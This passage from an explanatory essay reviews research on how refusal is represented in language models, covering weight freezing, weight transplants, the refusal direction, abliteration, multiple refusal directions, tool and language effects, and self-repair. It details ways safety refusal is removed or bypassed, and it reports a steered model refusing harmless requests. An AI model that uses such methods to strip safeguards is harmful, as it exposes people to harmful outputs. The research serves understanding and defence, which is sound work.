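If refusal depends on a small set of weights, an obvious defence is to freeze them during any further training. A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for customers could do this. Freezing would not protect an open-weight model, because anyone who has the file can train all of its weights.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on the smaller Llama 2 chat model. They fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, which often weakens refusal, while freezing a growing share of the weights, starting with those they had ranked most important to safety. The table shows how much the model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

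| Share of weights locked | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Locking helped noticeably when training was very short. But with 100 examples, locking two thirds of the weights reduced harmful compliance only from 0.94 to 0.89.

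This is consistent with the removal experiment, in which removing 3% of the weights was enough to break refusal. That experiment shows only that refusal needs certain weights. Freezing those weights would protect refusal only if every way of losing refusal involved changing them. Similarly, if the developer of the registration program made the check and its branch impossible to alter, a cracker who could edit the instructions before the check could still make the program jump past it.

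A network offers many more ways round. With two thirds of the weights locked, more than two billion are still free to change. Locked weights in a middle layer go on doing the same calculation, but free weights in earlier layers can change the numbers that go into it, and free weights in later layers can outweigh what comes out. The model's choice between refusing and complying depends on a difference between two scores:

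$$m = z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{comply}}$$

Here $z_{\text{refuse}}$ is the model's score for the most likely first word of a refusal, and $z_{\text{comply}}$ is its score for the most likely first word of a helpful answer. If $m$ is positive, the refusal word scores higher. Training can make $m$ negative by raising $z_{\text{comply}}$ without lowering $z_{\text{refuse}}$.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found something close to this in a model that had lost much of its refusal after training on 100 harmless examples. They converted the residual stream after each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. On harmful requests, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, much as before the training. But the score for complying now rose earlier and went higher, so $m$ never became positive. They did not freeze any weights,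 but freezing those that produce the refusal signal would have protected something that the training left largely in place anyway.

The ease of repair supports the same conclusion. After the model had been trained on 100 harmless examples, training it on ten refusals brought harmful compliance back to 0. Even after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough. Guo and colleagues infer that the model had kept its internal representation of which requests are harmful. That is plausible, although a model might also relearn refusal quickly without having kept much.

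They go further and place the decisive change in the last layer. When they copied the residual stream after that layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, $m$ recovered 97% of the difference between the two models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model computes its next word from that final stream, so copying it would restore nearly all of the difference wherever the change had happened. Their measurements of the weights are more informative. Fine-tuning made refusal about 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the last layer's MLP weights, but made accuracy on science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive. This shows that refusal became fragile in the last layer, though the competing signal may have come from elsewhere.

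Other defences leave all the weights free and steer the training away from directions that matter to safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why this can fail too. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the damage to safe behaviour is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is a table that records how sensitive the behaviour is to movement in each direction. A few directions account for most of the sensitivity. Training on an unrelated task may start out at right angles to all of them. But the direction of fastest improvement on the task turns as the weights move, and it can turn towards the sensitive directions.

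Under Springer and colleagues' assumptions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of the training time $t$. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least with $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. The result applies to early training and assumes that the new task bends the path towards the sensitive directions, which researchers would have to measure for each task.

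Li and colleagues cite two other teams who found that locking the parts they had identified did preserve safety during fine-tuning. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, also found that locking helped substantially. Their measure of harmfulness, averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of disguised ones, was 53.84 after fine-tuning with no weights locked, 33.95 with 10% locked and 18.43 with half locked. They measured harm differently from Wei and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but locking clearly had a larger effect than in Wei and colleagues' study.

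Kim and colleagues did better still by changing what they locked. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two weights, $a + b$. If a developer locks $a$, training can still change the sum by changing $b$. The same two weights can also be described by their sum, $s = a + b$, and their difference, $d = a - b$. If the developer locks $s$ instead, which is still only one number out of two, training can't change refusal but can still change $d$ to learn something new.

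Kim and colleagues re-expressed each table of weights in new coordinates, chosen so that the model's handling of harmful requests would involve few of them. Locking 10% of the numbers in these coordinates reduced harmfulness to 14.67, lower than locking half of the original weights did. How localised refusal appears therefore depends on the coordinates. Behaviour that involves many individual weights may involve far fewer combinations of them, but the model file lists only the individual weights.

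### Moving refusal into another model

Removal and locking both start from a model that refuses. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, which Mingyu Zong and two colleagues at the University of Southern California released in August 2026, instead starts from models without safety training. The researchers paired each of two such models with a safety-trained model of the same architecture. They copied chosen weights from the safety-trained model over the corresponding weights in the other, and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

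One pair is based on a 28-layer DeepSeek model, whose safety-trained version learned from about 15,000 additional examples. The other is based on a 32-layer Llama 3.1 model. The Llama pair is less closely matched because its safety-trained model was built from a version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The transplanted weights may therefore reflect instruction training as well as safety training.

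The researchers tested the hybrids only on requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the untrained model had answered, so a score of 30 out of 30 would mean that the transplant had carried over the whole difference. The table shows the results for three collections of harmful requests.

| Requests refused, out of 30 | DeepSeek pair, MLP weights | DeepSeek pair, attention weights | Llama pair, MLP weights | Llama pair, attention weights |
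|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The MLP weights restored more refusals in every comparison. Moving all the weights of five consecutive layers restored far fewer. In the DeepSeek pair, this restored between 1 and 11 refusals out of 30, depending on the position of the layers and the collection, and in the Llama pair it never restored more than one.

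The researchers repeated the test on the DeepSeek pair with 100 harmful requests, all of which the complete safety-trained model had refused. The MLP weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights 8. Windows of five layers at the start, middle and end of the network restored 8 each. The first half of the layers restored 24 refusals and the second half 44. These add up to only 68, so some refusals seem to need trained layers in both halves.

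The MLP weights also brought unwanted refusals. The researchers applied the same filter to harmless requests, keeping 100 that the safety-trained model had wrongly refused and the one without safety training had answered. The hybrid with the MLP weights refused 33 of them, so the weights behind proper refusals and those behind mistaken ones were at least partly in the same layers. Because the requests were filtered this way, the result doesn't mean that the hybrid would refuse a third of ordinary harmless requests.

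The researchers divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and moved one block at a time. Layers 8 to 11 did best most often. In the 100-request test, they restored 13 refusals, while each of the other blocks restored between 4 and 11. The researchers then built larger transplants by repeatedly adding whichever block increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 were added first in all six original searches, three for each pair.

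Little evidence supports this agreement in the Llama pair. Layers 8 to 11 restored two refusals on one collection and one refusal on another. On the third, no single block restored any, so the researchers broke the tie by counting other kinds of safe answer.

The number of refusals that the blocks restored together was not the sum of what each restored alone. In the 100-request test, the total rose from 13 refusals with one block to 29 with two, although the second block had restored at most 7 on its own. As more blocks were added, the total rose to 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last block. Refusals also fell at some point in five of the six original searches, in one case from 8 to 4 when a seventh block was added.

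An added block might reduce refusal because it was trained alongside the other trained blocks, and in a hybrid it receives inputs it never received in training. Some weights may also work against refusal. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered least to safety, the smaller Llama 2 chat model became slightly harder to manipulate.

But chance could produce a similar pattern. The models' answers were partly random, and a fall from 64 to 61 is well within what chance could cause in 100 requests. The search method also tends to inflate the score at every step except the last, because the researchers kept the block with the best result, which may just have been lucky. At the last step only one block was left to choose. For the DeepSeek pair, the fall came at that step in two of the three original searches and again in the larger test. The rise from 13 to 29 is harder to explain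 by luck, and is better evidence that the blocks interact.

### How small the parts are

The MLP weights restored more refusals than the attention weights, but there are also far more of them. By the published dimensions of the DeepSeek model, its MLP layers hold about 5.7 billion of its 7.6 billion weights, while its attention layers hold about 0.8 billion, a seventh as many as the MLP layers. In the 100-request test, the MLP weights restored between seven and eight times as many refusals as the attention weights, roughly in proportion to their number. Over the three smaller collections, they restored 63 refusals against 17, less than four times as many, so the attention weights restored more refusals per weight.

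In the Llama pair, the MLP weights outnumber the attention weights by about four to one, but they restored 42 refusals against 5, more than their number alone would predict. This comparison is rough, because refusals need not increase in proportion to the number of weights. Still, the MLP layers make up roughly three quarters of the DeepSeek model, so finding that refusal is "in the MLP layers" localises it only weakly.

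The evidence for a special block is modest by the same standard. Each of the DeepSeek model's seven MLP blocks contains about 0.8 billion weights, as many as all the model's attention layers together. If the seven blocks had contributed equally to the 61 refusals, each would have restored about nine, but the block spanning layers 8 to 11 restored 13. That block may matter more than the others, but most of the refusals needed weights outside it.

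Li and colleagues had similar trouble with an earlier claim that a few consecutive middle layers are responsible for safety. They confirmed that the middle layers begin to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, but couldn't reproduce the step meant to identify exactly which layers mattered.

Wei and colleagues removed a much smaller share of a model's weights, but 3% of seven billion is still some 200 million numbers. At two bytes each, they would fill about 400 megabytes, whereas the instruction in the registration program took up a few bytes. The experiment also did not show that these weights are close together, because the search selected candidates from every layer. Refusal depended on a small fraction of the weights, scattered through the model, so "sparse" describes the result better than "localised".

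A large number of weights gives little protection by itself, because a computer can change 200 million numbers almost as easily as one. Most of the difficulty is in finding which ones to change, as with the hidden checks in the graph game.

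## One direction in thirteen chat models

Refusal looks much more compact in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, than in the weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They found that refusal in each model depended on a single direction in the residual stream. Erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

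### A direction in a list of two numbers

Suppose the residual stream had two entries instead of thousands, and the refusal direction were $r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length one. A harmful request produces the activations $(5,\ 5)$ and a harmless one produces $(1.4,\ 0.2)$. The dot product measures how far each of them points along $r$:

$$r\cdot(5,\ 5) = 3 + 4 = 7 \qquad\qquad r\cdot(1.4,\ 0.2) = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1$$

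Removing the direction from activations $h$ means subtracting exactly that much of $r$:

$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r$$

The harmful request becomes $(5,\ 5) - 7\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$, whose dot product with $r$ is zero. The harmless request becomes $(1.4,\ 0.2) - (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which is also $(0.8,\ -0.6)$. Later parts of the model receive the same numbers for both requests, so they can't treat them differently. Adding the direction has the opposite effect. Adding $6r = (3.6,\ 4.8)$ to the harmless request's original activations gives $(5,\ 5)$, the original activations of the harmful request.

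Deleting one entry would not have worked. Setting the first entry to zero, for example, turns the harmful request into $(0,\ 5)$, which still has a component of 4 along $r$.

Removing a direction from a list of two entries destroys half of what the list can express. A real stream might have 3,584 entries, and removing one direction leaves 3,583 others at right angles to it. This is why the change can affect refusal strongly and other abilities only a little.

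### What the experiment found

In a preview of the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the researchers describe first looking for the neurons and attention heads behind refusal. They found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it, so they turned to the information in the stream. They guessed that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate signal, roughly "should refuse", which then leads to the refusal. If so, erasing the signal should prevent refusals and adding it should cause them.

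They tested the first prediction on 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and physical harm. They counted stock refusal phrases, as Wei and colleagues did, but also had a second model judge whether each answer was safe. The second measure gives some protection against counting incoherent text as compliance. After they removed the direction, refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers became much more common.

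To test the second prediction, they added the direction while the models processed 128 harmless instructions. One model then refused to list five books about machine learning, on the grounds that this would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

Together, the two tests showed that the models needed the direction to refuse harmful requests and that adding it was enough to produce refusals. This is stronger evidence than the transplants of weights between models, which showed only that some weights were sufficient to produce refusals.

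Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports one exception, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Accuracy on it fell by 3 to 8 percentage points in the seven models they measured. They also found other refusal directions whose removal caused a drop about 40% smaller on average, so some of the damage probably came from an imprecise direction and not from the loss of refusal itself. In one model studied in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), removing refusal changed the moral judgement score by only 0.02.

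Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them to make the removal permanent. This is usually called abliteration, and some researchers now train models to withstand it.

### One channel, many writers

A single direction in the activations is not a single place in the weights. The residual stream is a sum, so the amount of it that lies along $r$ is a sum as well. Leaving out the rescaling steps, the amount after the last layer $L$ is

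$$r\cdot h_L = r\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(r\cdot a_\ell + r\cdot m_\ell\right)$$

where $h_0$ represents the input, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $\ell$ add. A 32-layer model has 64 such parts. Suppose each of them added 0.1 along $r$, for a total of 6.4. An experimenter who switched off one part at a time would always find 6.3 left and might conclude that none of the parts mattered. Erasing the direction would remove all 6.4.

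Refusal can therefore be spread across many weights and still depend on one shared channel, much as 25 licence checks can depend on one stored answer. This would help explain why the searches for weights found candidates in every layer. It also fits what Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, where adding the direction at one layer is enough to cause refusals, but stopping them requires erasing it at every layer. If it were erased at only one layer, later layers could presumably write it again.

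The size of the edit depends on how one describes it. Abliteration changes every table of weights that writes to the residual stream, which in the largest models means billions of numbers. But Reblitz-Richardson describes the change as rank-one, the simplest kind that can still alter every entry in a table. The direction that defines it is a list of a few thousand numbers. At two bytes each, a direction of 3,584 numbers takes up about 7 kilobytes, while the weights that Wei and colleagues removed take up some 400 megabytes. The direction is therefore much closer in size to a software patch of a few bytes.

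Reblitz-Richardson also found that the channel is narrow when the model is about to answer. In four models from different developers, the activations at that point varied along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions. He reports the same measure for three models while they were still processing the text of a request, and it was above 33 in each.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues showed that directions other than the one Arditi and colleagues found also control refusal. They looked for regions in which every direction controls refusal, and found cone-shaped ones. Each cone is built from a few directions at right angles to each other and contains every weighted sum of them with no negative weights. A cone built from two directions is a quarter of a plane, and one built from three is shaped like the corner of a room.

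They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and measured how well removing each one stopped refusals. The weakest directions became less effective as the cones gained dimensions, especially in smaller models.

A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily contain five separate safeguards. Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the amount along the other unchanged at that point in the calculation. But the next layer applies a non-linear function to the whole stream, and what it writes along the second direction may depend on what it received along the first. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers.

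They therefore set a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly passed and still affected refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect than those before. Removing several of them together weakened refusal more than removing one, which was not the case for several versions of the original direction taken from different layers. This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

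It contradicts the claim that only one direction matters, but not the finding that removing one direction is usually enough. Suppose a model refuses whenever two independent signals add up to more than 5. If a request produces signals of 4 and 2, the model refuses, and removing either signal stops the refusal. If a request produces signals of 8 and 6, the model refuses unless both are removed. An arrangement like this would fit both sets of results. If each mechanism could produce a refusal by itself, removing one would have changed very little.

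So the extra directions do not make refusal a distributed safeguard that survives the loss of any small part. They may provide some extra protection against the most clearly harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues add that their method used the same example answers as targets for all the directions, which may have kept it from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Recognising harm and refusing

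Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what their direction represents. In the preview, they say it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person would have a name for. Removing it would be like breaking the long serial-number check if it is the model's representation of harm, but more like changing the branch after the check if it is only the signal that leads to a refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two distinct directions. Adding either one can make a model refuse, so they designed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

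For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in a Llama 2 model. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one, so it is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

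A commenter on the researchers' summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not refusing, because a model that truly refused would not answer the question at all. The researchers replied that the "refusal direction" is named for its effect, that it seems to make words of refusal more likely, and that "No" can be such a word. The test therefore shows that the direction does not change the model's judgement of harm, but it does not show whether the model has a general concept of declining.

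Two further results fit the comparison with the branch, because in both the model's harm signal survives, as the serial-number check does in the cracked registration program. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal for harmfulness had hardly changed after training that made models accept harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that a harm direction recovered by the researcher Llorente-Saguer survives abliteration.

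One reason for caution about the harm signal is that a harm direction may partly reflect the wording of requests, according to an argument cited in the same 2026 paper. Zhao and colleagues used their harm direction to build a detector that did about as well as a specialised safety model. But the 2026 paper found that, across 15 models, such detectors did no better than the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate.

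Researchers also disagree about how far apart the two directions are. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a way to couple them, again found them separable. But Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found them closely aligned, with cosine similarities between 0.76 and 0.97 of the highest value that noise in the estimates allowed. Part of the explanation may be where each team measured the directions. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the user's text and refusal at the markers that follow it, while Rodríguez and colleagues measured both just before the answer. By then, the model may have turned its judgement of harm into a decision to refuse. Nobody has yet shown that this accounts for the whole difference.

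Reblitz-Richardson offers a link between the two. Using 42 pairs of matched requests in one model, he copied increasing amounts of the model's moral information from one request to the other. The more he copied, the further the model's moral judgement shifted, but its tendency to refuse stopped shifting once he had copied a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information. The model seems to contain much more moral information than it uses in refusing. However, a less thorough comparison suggested that at least one of three other models draws on moral information more broadly.

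### Eleven ways of declining

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A user may ask for something the model can't do, leave out necessary details, or treat the model as if it had a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of about 66 to 53 degrees.

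These directions had almost the same effect on refusals when the researchers added them. They used 200 requests, half of which deserved a refusal, and chose them so that each model initially refused half of the requests that deserved it and half of those that did not. In one model, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% of the first group and 93% of the second. Weaker pushes followed much the same pattern, which suggests that the similarity did not arise only because the researchers had pushed every direction to its limit. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left refusals in another model at about half.

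Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories.

A simple picture accounts for both results. Suppose each direction $d_i$ is an equal mixture of a shared part $s$ and a private part $u_i$, all of length one and at right angles:

$$d_i = \frac{s + u_i}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad d_i\cdot d_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{ for any two kinds}$$

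Adding any $d_i$ also adds some of $s$, so any of them would make the model refuse. Suppose a request activates $d_2$ and the experimenter removes $d_1$. This leaves $d_2 - \tfrac12 d_1$, which still contains half of the original amount of $s$. If the request activated $d_1$ instead, nothing would be left. Joad and colleagues found something similar when they broke the activations down into simpler features. A small core of features appeared across all kinds of refusal, and a longer tail appeared in only one or a few.

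The cosine values alone are weak evidence for a shared core. Joad and colleagues measured them just before the answer, where the activations vary along far fewer than the space's 3,584 dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson calculated that unrelated directions at this point can reach a similarity of 0.4 or 0.5 by chance, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in the full space. The models' behaviour when the directions are added or removed is better evidence.

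Removing the safety direction turned only 2 to 14% of refusals into other answers, depending on the model, when tested on a pool that mixed all kinds of requests. That seems too low if safety refusals collapsed, unless the pool contained few of them. Joad and colleagues also report that removing another direction turned 70 to 87% of refusals in the pool into other answers, and conclude that the different kinds of refusal have a large component in common.

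These results are compatible with the original experiment, which tested only harmful requests when it measured whether removing the direction stops refusals. They do conflict with the broader idea that one direction mediates every refusal. Zhao and colleagues' observation that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories is also compatible with these results, because their categories were all types of harm, and the safety categories resembled one another most in Joad and colleagues' comparison.

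The directions mainly change how the model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. When the researchers added the harm direction on questions about the model, it kept refusing, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size left the rate at 2.2 or lower. When the researchers strengthened features linked to harm on ordinary questions, the model sometimes refused those too, and described learning Spanish as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

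They also weakened each kind of refusal separately. Switching off 250 features aligned with harm reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off features aligned with the other direction reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. But each group contained only 10 to 20 requests, and the fall to 35% was mostly a change of wording, since the model gave fewer formal refusals but more evasive answers, and disclosed hardly more than before.

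### With tools and in other languages

A shared channel should carry refusals in any setting where the model uses it. Many models now work as agents, calling software tools to search a database, change a file or send a message. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks in conversation and with tools. Refusal rates fell by 16 to 84 percentage points when the models could use tools and had instructions to act. Showing the models the tools but telling them to reply in ordinary prose produced 35 to 88% of that fall.

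The models still represented harm when tools were present. A harm direction from ordinary conversation could separate harmful tasks from harmless ones in that setting, with scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the harm directions in the two settings differed, with cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.71, and partly different neurons contributed to them.

The largest change was in how strong the harm signal had to be before the model refused. In conversation, most of the models refused nearly every harmful task, even those with the weakest signals. With tools, refusals began only at a much higher signal level. If the refusal direction works like a branch, its condition is closer to "harm above some level", and the level depends on the setting. Some of the measured gap may come from how compliance was judged. The researchers used a second model to judge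 it in conversation, but with tools they checked which calls the model made.

The refusal direction seems more stable across languages. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages. When they removed a direction found with English requests, refusals fell in all the languages. Removing directions found with German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance, to about 90% or more in every language in which the models normally refused reliably. The refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

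Yoruba was the weak point, since the models often complied in it before anyone had changed them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction behaved much like the English one. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little effect in English and no measurable effect even in their own languages.

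Raw compliance would have hidden this. A rate of 92% can rise by only 8 points, so Ivanova divided each change by the room that was left:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

By this measure, removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik ($\Delta = 0$). The model continued to comply with 92% of requests, so the raw compliance rate might have looked like a success.

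Her result conflicts with the strong claim that refusal directions are parallel in all languages, but supports the weaker claim that they are parallel in languages in which the model has learned to refuse. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests barely differ, so a direction has little to capture. Adding the English direction still cut compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the later part of the mechanism, which turns a harm signal into a refusal, partly works in these languages. The earlier part, which should detect the harm and produce that signal, seems to be missing.

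### How far a direction resembles a branch

A cracker who reverses a branch switches between two outcomes, but the effect of a direction is graded. As Khindkar and Povarova added more of the harm direction to questions about the model, the rate of words about danger rose from 2.6 to 4.0, 7.1, 9.5 and 10.4. Rodríguez and colleagues removed refusal directions by degrees and found that refusals involving tools weakened sooner than refusals in conversation. They treat this as only suggestive, since the directions may not fit both settings equally well.

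Erasing a direction also affects much more of the system than changing one branch of a program, because it alters what nearly every part of the network can pass on. A cracker knows exactly what has changed, since every other instruction stays as it was, but researchers can discover side effects like lower TruthfulQA scores only by testing for them.

Success is also harder to establish. One run shows whether a cracked program starts without a valid serial number. A model without its refusal direction may still refuse some requests and give useless answers to others, so researchers have to estimate rates from samples. If an altered model complies with 95 of 100 requests, its true rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. A count of refusal phrases suggested that Khindkar and Povarova had removed most refusals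 of questions about the model, but a judge's ratings of what the answers disclosed barely changed.

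## Whether a network makes up for a part that is removed

A program usually fails completely if one essential instruction is missing, but people often expect a neural network to get only slightly worse when it loses a part. That expectation is older than language models, and it depends on assumptions that may not hold when someone chooses which part to remove.

### Where the expectation comes from

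*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network could store what it knows. In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing, such as chimpanzees. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units stands for chimpanzees, and each of those units also takes part in the patterns for many other things. Storing a new fact slightly changes a very large number of weights. These changes add up for that fact and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. As a result, nobody can point to the place where the network stores a particular memory.

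In a network like this, losing any single weight should not erase a memory. Losing a few weights should make many memories slightly less accurate, and losing more should make them gradually worse, which researchers call graceful degradation. But Hinton and colleagues also expected a system to have separate modules for very different kinds of information, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. Spreading a memory over a module does not protect it if the whole module is lost.

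The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, had already asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that each fail with some small probability $\varepsilon$. In these lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, his simplest answer was to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the result of the vote is wrong with probability

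$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

The term $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$ is the chance that at least two copies are wrong, and $\varepsilon$ appears because the part that counts the votes can also fail. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the vote reduces the error rate from 5% to about 1.7%. Further voting can't reduce it below 1%, because the part that counts the final vote still fails that often. If $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, voting can't stop errors from accumulating until the output is no better than a coin toss.

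Von Neumann avoided depending on a single final part by sending every signal, including the last one, along a bundle of lines. In his design, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation goes wrong about 3 times in 100 when each bundle has 1,000 lines, but a few times in ten billion when each has 10,000.

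### Random faults and chosen ones

Those figures depend on the faults being independent. Von Neumann shuffled the lines between stages because a majority vote is much less useful when faults occur together, and he admitted that a constant failure rate was unrealistic. An adversary departs much further from his assumptions by putting every fault where it does the most harm. Forcing just over 700 of the 10,000 lines in the final bundle to the wrong value makes the output unreadable every time.

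Increasing the number of lines from 1,000 to 10,000 makes a random failure about a hundred million times less likely, but an adversary has to change only ten times as many. Protection against an adversary grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, as Chang and Atallah claimed for networks of guards.

The protection a safeguard gets from having many parts also depends on how the work is divided among them. Suppose a model refuses whenever its parts' contributions towards refusal add up to more than 1, and for a harmful request the contributions of a hundred parts add up to 2.

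If the hundred parts contribute 0.02 each, removing any 40 of them still leaves a total of 1.2. Even an adversary who knows everything about the model has to remove 50.

If one part contributes 1.5 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.5, removing that one part is enough to stop the refusal. Yet this model looks robust against random damage, because it still refuses in 99 of 100 cases after losing one random part and in 60 of 100 after losing 40.

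If a hundred equal parts all act through one channel, losing any 40 of them again leaves 1.2, but losing the channel leaves 0. The refusal direction seems to be such a channel.

### Later layers that compensate

The example assumes that each remaining part contributes the same amount as before. In a transformer, later layers read what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so their output can change when an earlier part is missing. This change happens while the model processes a single input, without any change to the remaining weights. Researchers call the change self-repair if it makes up for some of the loss. They study it through ablation, which means switching off a part or replacing its output to see what depends on it.

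In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output raises the score of the model's preferred next word. Its total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

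Later layers accounted for the difference. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the preferred word. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, and after an ablation they lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. If refusal repaired itself to the same degree, removing a part that contributed 1.5 to a total of 2 would lower the total only to 1.55, and the model would still refuse.

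This model showed self-repair even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which researchers had previously suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training, and so favours networks that can do without them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect.

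*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the difference between what a head adds to the score of the correct next word and how much that score falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, from very little to enough to raise the score above its original value.

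Some of this self-repair happens because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before converting it into word scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

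Another part of the effect came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract a head and do so less when it is missing. In one model, the most important of these neurons alone often made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution. But different neurons mattered for different texts. In another model, no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16% of the cases examined, so the model did not seem to have a fixed set of neurons that make up for missing heads.

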